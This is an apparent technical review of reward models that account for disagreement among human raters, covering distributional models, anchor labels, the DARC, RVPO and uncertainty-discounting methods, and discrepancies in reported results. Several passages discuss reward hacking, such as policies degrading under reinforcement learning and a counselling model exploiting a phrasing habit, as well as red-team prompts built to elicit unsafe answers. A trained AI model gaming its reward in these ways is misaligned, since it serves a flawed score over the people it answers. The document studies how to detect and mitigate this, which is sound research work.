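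They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which one set of raters was told to prefer helpful and honest answers and another to prefer answers that didn't go along with harmful requests. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction the raters were given. $r^2$ was 0.89 and 0.77 when they trained on each part alone, but 0.53 on the combined data. The unexplained share rose from 11% and 23% to 47%, as it should if the measure works. However, opposite instructions are an easy case to detect, and ordinary differences in taste will probably raise the unexplained share less.

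The measure also doesn't identify the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both an annotator's random errors and differences between annotators as hidden context. If everyone had identical tastes but judged carelessly, a correctly fitted model would still predict a wide spread. In the notation used earlier for a panel of raters, $\sigma^2$ estimates $\tau^2 + \omega^2$, the sum of systematic disagreement and label noise. Separating the two still requires repeated judgements from the same people.

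### How well do these models find contested pairs?

Zhang and colleagues adapted the mean-and-variance form to use annotators' graded labels. The difference between two answers' scores is normally distributed with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ allows for people judging similar answers alike. During training, they set it to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 as a significant preference for A, with the same cut-offs in reverse for B. Here are the labels the model would predict for two pairs with the same gap of 0.5 between the means, taking $\rho$ as 0.

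| Standard deviation of each answer | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 42% | 42% | 8% | under 1% |
| 2 | 36% | 14% | 14% | 12% | 24% |

Training brings these predicted shares close to the annotators' actual votes. The team flags contested pairs by comparing the gap between the means with the two standard deviations. They also trained a categorical model on HelpSteer2's ratings, and it flags pairs using the predicted probabilities of ratings of 1 and 5.

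| | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, individual labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Categorical | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

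Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer an annotator chose. The original loss had poor accuracy, while the graded version was as accurate as Bradley–Terry. The best distributional model beat the best single-score model by 0.16 in AUROC on each dataset, which is the paper's main result for these models.

Part of that gain comes from a baseline that did worse than chance. On MultiPref, strongly contested pairs have unusually large gaps, so treating a small gap as a sign of disagreement ranks them in the wrong direction. Treating a large gap as the sign instead would raise the AUROC from 0.438 to 0.562, only about 0.05 below the best distributional model. On HelpSteer2, the same reversal gives at most 0.52, so the categorical model's 0.648 is a more convincing improvement. Each test set has about 70 strongly contested pairs, which gives each AUROC a standard error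 of roughly 0.04.

An AUROC of 0.648 is also modest in practice. Suppose 15% of pairs are strongly contested, as in HelpSteer2, and the warning scores for contested and other pairs follow normal curves of equal width. If the developer accepts false alarms on 15% of the other pairs, the model would flag 31% of the contested ones. Only 27% of the flagged pairs would be strongly contested, compared with 15% if pairs were picked at random, so a person would still have a lot of checking to do.

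Zhang and colleagues applied the categorical model to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests in which a language model grades the answers. They ranked the prompts by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and in another 8 the prompt was underspecified. WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer in all 21. The paper gives no comparable count for lower-ranked prompts, so it's hard to say how much the ranking helped find these cases.

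### Why comparisons leave the spread open

Suppose the ratings of two answers follow normal distributions. A has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3, while B has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. A wins 62% of comparisons. If all four numbers are multiplied by ten, A still wins 62%, because the gap between the means and the spread grow together. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation in a dataset by the same positive constant leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged. A predicted standard deviation of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself.

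Rescaling all the scores together doesn't change which answer has the higher mean or the wider spread, though it does change how strongly a given KL penalty restrains reinforcement learning. The bigger problem is that people only compare answers that respond to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't force different prompts onto the same scale. A spread of 3 on one prompt could represent less disagreement than a spread of 1 on another, so a developer can't rely on spread to find contested prompts. The $r^2$ measure has the same weakness because it averages over prompts.

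The spread is even harder to estimate with only two answers per prompt. If A's standard deviation were 1 and B's were 3, A would still win 62% of the time, so you can't tell from the votes which answer divides people. Comparisons with a third answer would help. For example, A would beat an answer with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in 83% of comparisons if A's own standard deviation were 3, and in 98% if it were 1. Preference datasets often have just two answers per prompt, so the network can estimate the spread only from similarities with answers to other prompts.

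Fang and colleagues found that the means and standard deviations predicted by an ordinary mean-and-variance model were strongly correlated on HelpSteer2. This suggests that the standard deviations carried little information beyond what was already in the means.

The graded labels in the previous test remove some of the ambiguity. Their cut-offs are fixed at 0.5 and 1.5, so multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten would make predicted ties almost disappear, which wouldn't match the votes. But swapping the two standard deviations within a pair doesn't change the predicted labels, so graded comparisons of a single pair still can't show which answer is contested.

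### Two thresholds for each answer

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding information about individual answers. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. This amounts to grading each answer as bad, normal or good. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of people for whom the answer passes each threshold, and let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$ be the matching points on the standard normal curve. Then

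$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

With thresholds at ratings of 4 and 7, the two answers work out as follows.

| | Share rating it above 4 | Share rating it above 7 | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 3/1 = 3 | 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 |
| B | 98% | 16% | 2 | −1 | 3/3 = 1 | 4 + 1 × 2 = 6 |

One threshold wouldn't be enough, because a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 would also put 84% of people above 4. With two thresholds, the tenfold version of A no longer fits, because 99% of people would rate it above 4.

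A real dataset has one grade per answer rather than a percentage, so the network estimates the percentages by generalising from similar answers. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first fits the share of annotators who preferred each answer in a pair, and the second, whose weight the developer chooses, fits the grades.

The paper proves that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as both kinds of data grow, with an error limited by the smaller dataset. The guaranteed rate is slow when answers have many features. If an answer had ten features and the functions had two derivatives, halving the error would take 128 times as much data. Language models represent text with thousands of features, so the theorem is of little use for estimating how much data a developer would need.

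### Where the grades came from

Existing preference datasets rarely include such grades, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other models, either the Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek-V4 models acting as a judge. Each model gave an answer a numerical score, and the team set the two thresholds at fixed points in the distribution of scores.

This changes what the anchors measure, because the proof assumes that a grade reflects the satisfaction of a randomly chosen person, so that a divisive answer would get a mixture of good and bad grades. A single model gives each answer one score, which either passes a threshold or doesn't. If the network could predict the other model's grades perfectly, the second loss would push the learned standard deviation of every answer towards zero, however much people disagreed. The learned standard deviation is probably a compromise between the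 split votes and the network's uncertainty about the other model's grades.

In simulations, where the true values were known, the anchored model recovered both means and spreads, unlike models trained only on comparisons. On real data, anchors weakened the correlation between the predicted mean and spread. That is encouraging, but a predicted spread can be independent of the mean and still not match how much people disagree.

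The anchored models were usually more accurate. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models with 3 billion parameters ranked correctly. RewardBench is a standard test for reward models, and PPE-P is a collection of human preferences.

| | Trained on MultiPref, RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3, RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, fractional labels | 71.7 | 79.4 | 60.9 |
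| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1 | 82.7 | 63.0 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4 | 79.9 | 61.4 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4 | 83.8 | 61.4 |

The gains on human preferences are smaller and don't always appear. Among models trained on MultiPref, Bradley–Terry with fractional labels scored 59.3% on PPE-P, compared with 58.2% with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a test with smaller models, those trained with only half of the anchor labels still beat nearly every baseline on RewardBench.

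Next, the team optimised a 1-billion-parameter policy against reward models trained on MultiPref and measured quality with UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model, on 500 held-out prompts. In best-of-n, the anchored models gave better answers than the three baselines, which all performed about equally well. Skywork's anchors worked best. Answers improved further when the team ranked them by a low quantile of the predicted distribution, a cautious rule discussed with the other remedies in the next section.

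The baselines differed more under reinforcement learning. Quality fell quickly with majority-label Bradley–Terry and with the mean-and-variance model without anchors, while the anchored models stayed stable. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking. The mean-and-variance model had trained on the same vote shares as the fractional-label Bradley–Terry model, so giving a reward model a second output evidently isn't enough to prevent this decline.

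It's unclear how much of the anchored models' success comes from modelling disagreement, because they also learned from a strong external model's grades and none of the baselines did. A Bradley–Terry model trained on Skywork's grades too might have improved as much, and comparing the two would show whether the predicted spread matters. The test also can't show whether the chosen answers satisfied people who disagree, because UltraRM-13b gives each answer a single score.

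### Rewording the answer

Another approach takes less computation and needs no new reward model. Zou and colleagues generate several reworded versions of an answer, score each with an ordinary reward model, and use the standard deviation of the scores to estimate how much people would disagree. Four to sixteen rewordings added only 1.5% to 3.2% to the time needed to produce an answer, because generating the candidate answers takes most of that time.

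Across prompts, the estimated spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.70) with the spread of ratings from several people who judged the same answers. Of the 100 prompts with the highest estimates, 64 were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most, compared with 20 expected by chance.

Some of that agreement comes from simpler properties of the answers. Longer answers contain more that can affect a reward model's score and more for people to disagree about. When nearly everyone rates an answer 9 or 10, the ratings can't differ much. The rank correlation fell to 0.41 after controlling for length and average reward.

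A second measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau, was 0.31 even without those controls. Ignoring ties, this means the estimate and the human ratings put about 66% of prompt pairs in the same order. A rank correlation of 0.65 would normally go with about 73%. Ties among the human ratings may explain some of the difference. Any correlation with the spread of human ratings also tends to be too low when that spread is calculated from only a few ratings, because it is then unreliable.

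The method measures how much one network's score changes when an answer is reworded, so it has no direct information about people. It can flag disagreement where there is none, often because a small change of phrasing moves the score even though no reader would care. It can also miss real disagreement, often about whether an answer is valid or complete, which rewording doesn't change. For instance, if a reply to a grieving user offers religious comfort, every rewording will offer it too, so the score may barely change even though readers are sharply divided.

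Rewording can also fail to reveal a reward model's biases. If the model overrates long answers and every version is long, all the scores will be too high by a similar amount. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried targeted rewrites that standardise length, formatting and flattering or apologetic phrases. They recommend using the measure to choose which prompts people should check, but say it isn't a calibrated estimate of how much people disagree.

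## Does penalising disagreement reduce the failures?

A developer with an estimate of how much people disagree about each answer can give up some average satisfaction to avoid the most contested ones. In the simplest version, the developer ranks answers by

$$\text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{spread}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the charge for disagreement. The spread can be across people's ratings, across a reward model's scores for rewordings of an answer, or across separate criteria. (The ensemble penalties described earlier charge for disagreement between reward models.) There are two quite different reasons to make such a charge, and they give different advice about how large it should be.

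### Two reasons to charge for spread

One reason is that the average may be wrong. Zou and colleagues suppose that a developer has $n$ independent ratings of each of $K$ candidate answers. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every answer's true mean $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu \;\geq\; \hat\mu - c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}} - \text{a smaller term}$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the answer's ratings and $c$ is a constant. The smaller term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Picking the answer with the highest lower bound means charging for $\hat\sigma$, but the charge shrinks towards zero as the developer collects more ratings.

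The other reason is risk aversion. A developer may prefer an answer that satisfies everyone moderately, even when both averages are known exactly. For small $\beta$, the entropic value defined earlier is approximately

$$\mu - \frac{\beta}{2}\sigma^2$$

The number of raters doesn't appear, so this charge never shrinks.

In the earlier example, four people in five rate answer A at 9 and the fifth rates it at 1, while everyone rates answer B at 7. A has the higher mean, 7.4, but its ratings have a standard deviation of 3.2. If each panel's ratings match those proportions, the two penalties give the following scores.

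| Raters | A, minus two standard errors | A, minus $\beta\sigma^2/2$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 7 |

With more than 256 raters, the confidence bound switches to A because the developer can be fairly sure that A's average is higher. The risk-averse rule still picks B after a million ratings. The confidence bound therefore addresses the noisy target and risk aversion addresses unequal outcomes, but neither fixes the wrong target. Bradley–Terry scoring already marks down good answers that divide people, so adding a penalty for spread can mark them down twice.

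The confidence bound can help a great deal when contested answers have noisier scores. In the earlier example with four raters per answer, the top-scoring of 64 answers was contested 91% of the time, and its true quality averaged −0.27. Subtracting two standard errors from each answer's average score lowers the contested share to 11% and raises the average true quality to −0.03, slightly better than a random pick. This improvement assumes that the developer knows each answer's true spread, which four ratings measure poorly. With a fixed penalty, a large enough search would also select contested answers again, so the penalty in the formula grows with $K$.

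Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the two penalties address different problems, but argue that a penalty on $\hat\sigma$ can serve both purposes, since high variance in preference data often reflects lasting disagreement. However, combining the penalties obscures which purpose is being served. A developer who keeps the penalty constant while collecting thousands of ratings is no longer correcting for uncertainty, and needs an ethical reason to prefer the less contested answer.

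Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, apply the first kind of reasoning to training. They treat the true reward as normally distributed around its estimate and look for the penalty that minimises the chance of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one. For small changes to the policy, the best penalty weights each change by the variance of the rewards involved. In their later paper, Banerjee and colleagues study a simplified problem and find that the best policy favours answers with a high ratio of estimated reward to variance. If probability is proportional to that ratio, an answer whose score has twice the standard deviation of another's needs four times the estimated reward to be equally likely.

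### A safety test with a low quantile

Distributional reward models predict the spread of scores as well as the mean, which makes it easy to apply a penalty for spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a penalty on the same Anthropic data as before, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for avoiding harm. For each of a set of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, they paired a safe answer with an unsafe one and counted how often each reward model scored the unsafe answer higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

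The cautious versions score an answer by the 1% quantile of its predicted score distribution, which only 1% of scores should fall below. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the unsafe answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
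| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Before the team applied the quantile, the distributional models chose the unsafe answer more often than the ordinary reward model did. The fair comparison is therefore between each distributional model's mean and its own quantile. Using the quantile instead of the mean reduced unsafe choices by a third in one model and by 58% in the other. Compared with the ordinary reward model trained on the same labels, the reductions were 19% and 47%.

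Using the quantile lowered the mean-and-variance model's helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. It did not lower the categorical model's accuracy, though that was already 2 points below the ordinary model's. The reward model trained only on harmlessness labels was much safer than any of these, but its helpfulness accuracy was no better than chance.

The disagreement in this test came from labelling instructions, not from differences between people. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, a developer who knew which instruction applied to each comparison could train separate reward models for helpfulness and harm, then choose how to combine them. The quantile is more useful when nobody recorded the reason for the disagreement, as when annotators interpret the same instruction differently. Such differences will usually be milder than the conflict between helping with a harmful request and refusing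 it, so the benefit will probably be smaller.

The team also didn't tune a policy against the quantile. Strong optimisation could favour answers whose spread the reward model underestimates, just as it favours answers whose mean the model overestimates. In a best-of-n test by Fang and colleagues, a low quantile improved the selected answers, which is some evidence that the rule can still work under optimisation.

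### How DARC chooses an answer

DARC leaves the policy unchanged and only affects which of its sampled answers the user sees. Zou and colleagues propose three versions. The basic rule picks the answer with the highest entropic value. A second version, DARC-τ, first excludes any answer whose risk premium (the mean minus the entropic value) exceeds a set budget. The third, DARC-ε, picks the answer with the smallest standard deviation among those whose entropic value is within a small margin of the best.

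Suppose three answers have normally distributed scores, and $\beta$ is 1.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Risk premium | Entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8.0 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 6.88 |
| Q | 7.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 7.28 |
| R | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 7.22 |

Ordinary best-of-n picks P, which has the highest mean, and basic DARC picks Q. R's entropic value is only 0.06 below Q's, so DARC-ε picks R if the margin is 0.25, the value used in the experiments. DARC-τ also picks R if the budget is 0.2, because P and Q exceed it.

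The main human test used 500 prompts. According to the paper, they came from MT-Bench, although the standard version of that benchmark has only 80 questions. Five people rated each answer from 0 to 10, without knowing which method had chosen it. The last column for each group of prompts gives the average rating on the worst-scoring tenth of that group.

| | All prompts: mean | Spread | Worst tenth | Contested fifth: mean | Spread | Worst tenth |
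|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.12 | 7.83 | 0.87 | 6.81 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 | 8.11 | 0.65 | 7.35 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

DARC-ε improved every figure. The worst-tenth figure reflects bad prompts rather than dissatisfied people, but the spread across raters also narrowed. The score from a rater two standard deviations below the mean would have risen from 6.22 to 6.98. The higher mean accounts for 0.52 of that 0.76-point gain, and the narrower spread for only 0.24.

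### Do the numbers hold up?

The paper summarises each method with a "Tradeoff" score, the mean minus about twice the spread. Two of these scores don't follow from the figures beside them. On contested prompts, basic DARC's should be 6.70 instead of 7.00, and DARC-ε's should be 7.04 instead of 7.34. The corrected scores are still far above best-of-n's 5.62, but basic DARC drops below DARC-τ. The paper also gives the mean of the ratings 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7 in one sample case as 7.6 instead of 7.2.

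A larger problem is that the paper reports two different sizes for the main effect. Zou and colleagues divide the prompts into five groups of 100 according to how much raters disagreed about the best-of-n answer. DARC-ε's average gain rises from 0.125 in the least contested group to 1.037 in the most contested. The average across all five groups is 0.52, which matches the main table. But in an appendix that tests whether the results depend on using ratings or pairwise preferences, the average gain in ratings is only 0.130, and it is 0.347 in the most contested fifth, which is defined in the same way.

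The counts of wins, ties and losses also differ. The first analysis has 155 wins, 301 ties and 44 losses, while the second has 259, 166 and 75. Different rules for what counts as a tie could explain this, but they can't change an average rating. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results. DARC-ε did better than best-of-n in both analyses, so the evidence that it does better is stronger than the evidence for how much better.

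### Why did the average go up?

Penalising disagreement should normally lower average satisfaction slightly, since the developer gives up some of it to reduce risk. If best-of-n had picked the answer with the highest true mean, no other rule choosing from the same candidates could have achieved a higher mean. The average rose from 7.56 to 8.08, so the scores used by best-of-n must have been wrong about which answers people would like.

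The reported gains almost certainly come from choosing answers with a reward model, with people only judging the results. The main text describes splitting human raters into two groups, one to choose answers and one to evaluate them. But according to an appendix, all the experiments chose answers using a reward model's scores for several rewordings of each answer. Another appendix compares different kinds of rewording, and its row for ordinary stylistic rewordings has a mean of 8.08, a spread of 0.55 and a worst tenth of 7.62, identical to the DARC-ε figures in the main human test.

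That makes over-optimisation of the reward model the most likely explanation. In the paper's automated test on MT-Bench, DARC-ε lowered the average reward-model score from 4.53 to 4.46 with one policy and from 4.09 to 3.96 with another. If the same happened in the human test, the reward-model score fell while people's satisfaction rose. When small changes in wording move an answer's score a lot, the score is unreliable whether or not people disagree about the answer, so avoiding such answers can correct the reward model's mistakes.

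Results for Best-of-Poisson, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, support the same conclusion. The method picks the highest-scoring answer from a random subset of the candidates, which weakens the optimisation without using any measure of disagreement. It raised the mean to 7.79, nearly as much as basic DARC did.

Zou and colleagues also grouped prompts by how closely the rewording measure matched human disagreement. DARC-ε's Tradeoff score improved by 0.85 in the group with the closest match and by 0.65 in the group with the worst. If most of the benefit came from finding answers that divide people, the improvement should have shrunk more where the measure was less accurate.

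The clearest sign of a separate effect on disagreement comes from a policy trained with robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation designed for noisy labels. Adding DARC-ε barely changed the policy's mean score, from 8.17 to 8.15, but reduced the spread from 0.69 to 0.58 and raised the score on the worst tenth of prompts from 7.20 to 7.60. This is closer to what a risk penalty should do when the scores are already fairly accurate.

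The sample answers show both effects. For the question of whether the transpose of a matrix product reverses the order of the matrices, best-of-n chose a correct but very long explanation, which raters scored from 3 to 8. DARC-ε chose a shorter one, which every rater scored 7 or 8. For a request for the third verse of a song that has no third verse, best-of-n chose an answer that invented a structure for the song and then supplied extended lyrics. Raters disagreed about this answer too, scoring it from 3 to 6, but it was a bad answer, and an accurate score would have ruled it out without a penalty for disagreement.

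### A charge across criteria

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, use almost the same formula for a different kind of spread. Their method scores each answer on several criteria and penalises answers that do well on some but badly on others. For each criterion, it first standardises the scores across all the answers sampled for a prompt, giving $Z_1, \ldots, Z_M$ for each answer. It then combines them as

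$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{e^{-kZ_1}+\cdots+e^{-kZ_M}}{M}$$

This is the entropic value with criteria in place of people and $k$ in place of $\beta$. Suppose one answer scores 1.5 and −0.5 on two criteria, and another scores 0.5 on both. Both have a mean of 0.5, but at $k = 2$ the first has an entropic value of −0.16 and the second has 0.5.

The team trained models to answer medical questions, using a language model to check each answer against 5 to 17 criteria. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring rubrics. The table gives average scores over five training runs for the largest model (14 billion parameters).

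| | Best score during training | Score after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the criteria | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest criterion only | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |

RVPO did better than averaging the criteria, especially late in training, when every method's score fell. But asking the judge for one overall score nearly matched RVPO's best result, and at 7 billion parameters the single score finished slightly ahead, at 0.160 compared with 0.152, so it isn't necessarily worse than combining several criteria cautiously. In a separate task that required calling software tools, RVPO learned the required format sooner than averaging did, but their final accuracy was about the same.

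Penalising disagreement across criteria can also increase the influence of noise, whereas a confidence bound reduces it. Montero and colleagues made one criterion useless by flipping half of its labels at random. A rule that used only the lowest score gave this criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while RVPO gave it 1.2 times. The extra weight did little visible harm, as HealthBench scores changed by no more than 0.008 in the corruption tests. However, the tests covered only a 3-billion-parameter model and errors unrelated to the content of the answers.

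The spread that RVPO penalises is between criteria, not between raters, so none of this shows that it protects dissatisfied people. Someone who cares only about clear writing could prefer the uneven answer. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, RVPO improved accuracy and completeness but somewhat reduced communication quality.

### Dividing by uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the spread instead of subtracting it. The method scores an action by

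$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is its estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is disagreement between several learned value estimates and $\sigma_h$ is disagreement between annotators. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of disagreement counts.

Dividing an estimated value by a term that grows with uncertainty raises the score when the value is negative. Suppose action X has an estimated value of −2 and a denominator of 2, while Y has a value of −1.5 and, with no uncertainty, a denominator of 1. X scores −1 and Y scores −1.5, so the worse action ranks higher. Singha proves that the discount behaves properly for positive values, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding a constant to all of them could change which answer wins.

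The experiments used simulated control tasks and three artificial annotators, not language models or people. In the main experiment, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid where some squares were traps that gave a tempting reward. Penalising disagreement reduced visits to the traps over the last 100 episodes from 4,289.5 to 274 on average, a fall of 93.6%. But it also reduced the agent's average reward per episode from 165.87 to 1.23.

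The paper describes this low reward as intentional, since the agent avoids rewards it shouldn't collect. That explains why the total fell, but not the size of the drop. An agent could avoid every trap by standing still. Reaching the real goal was worth 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent often failed to get there.

Like the other penalties when developers use them against over-optimisation, the method relies on some form of the assumption that the reward's errors tend to be larger where its estimates or its annotators disagree. Singha states this assumption explicitly. It is plausible for unfamiliar answers, but it fails when everyone makes the same mistake. The counselling model that learned to begin 60% of its replies with "Okay" was exploiting a habit that annotators had no reason to dispute, so a penalty for disagreement between them would not have stopped it.

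### Could the penalty make answers bland?

Penalising the standard deviation lowers an answer's score whether people disagree because some dislike it or because some love it. Suppose five people all rate one answer at 7, and rate another at 7, 7, 7, 7 and 10. The second is better for one person and worse for nobody. Its mean is 7.6 and its standard deviation is 1.2, so subtracting two standard deviations reduces its score to 5.2, below the first answer's 7.

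The exact entropic value avoids this mistake because it always rises when one person is happier and nobody is less happy. At $\beta = 1$, it is 7.2 for the second answer and 7.0 for the first. But DARC-ε, the version that did best in human evaluation, would still choose the first answer, because it picks the one with the smaller spread when the two entropic values are within 0.25 of each other. The person who would have been delighted with the second answer then gets one they rate 7.

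With only five ratings, choosing the first answer is easier to justify under a confidence bound, because a single 10 is weak evidence. With enough ratings, the penalty would become small enough for the second answer to score higher. If the penalty never shrinks, the developer will keep rejecting answers that a minority values highly, however much evidence there is that those answers are better on average.

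The political example in Zou and colleagues shows a milder form of this trade-off. The prompt asks whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against the American people. Best-of-n chose a forceful case against the agency, which raters scored 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC-ε chose a calmer account of the law, which they scored 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. Only the first rater preferred the forceful answer. The calm answer had the higher average, 7.2 compared with 5, so the penalty did no harm here. But the study's measures of average satisfaction, spread and bad prompts couldn't show whether DARC-ε's answers became less distinctive across hundreds of prompts.

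The college-aid example from Siththaranjan and colleagues is a harder case, because penalising disagreement could either help or hurt the poorer students. In that example, including the grant information raised the score by 10 points for 20% of students and lowered it by one point for the other 80%. Whether the penalty helps depends on how satisfied each group is without the information.

| | Wealthier 80% | Poorer 20% | Mean | Standard deviation |
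|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups start equal: grants left out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups start equal: grants included | −1 | 10 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Poorer students start lower: grants left out | 8 | 0 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Poorer students start lower: grants included | 7 | 10 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Including the grant information changes each group's satisfaction by the same amount whether the groups start equal or the poorer students start lower. If the groups start equal, any penalty above 0.27 standard deviations favours leaving the information out, even though including it raises the mean. If the poorer students start lower, the same penalty strengthens the case for including it.

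A developer can't tell from comparisons which case applies, because comparisons don't put different people's satisfaction on a common scale. A developer who wants to use a penalty to protect badly served users therefore needs satisfaction ratings that are comparable across people.

A developer who is only worried that an average might be wrong can also use the spread to decide where to collect more ratings. An answer with a high average and a wide spread is worth showing to another fifty raters. If its average stays high, the confidence penalty will shrink, and the answer can win even if raters still disagree about it.
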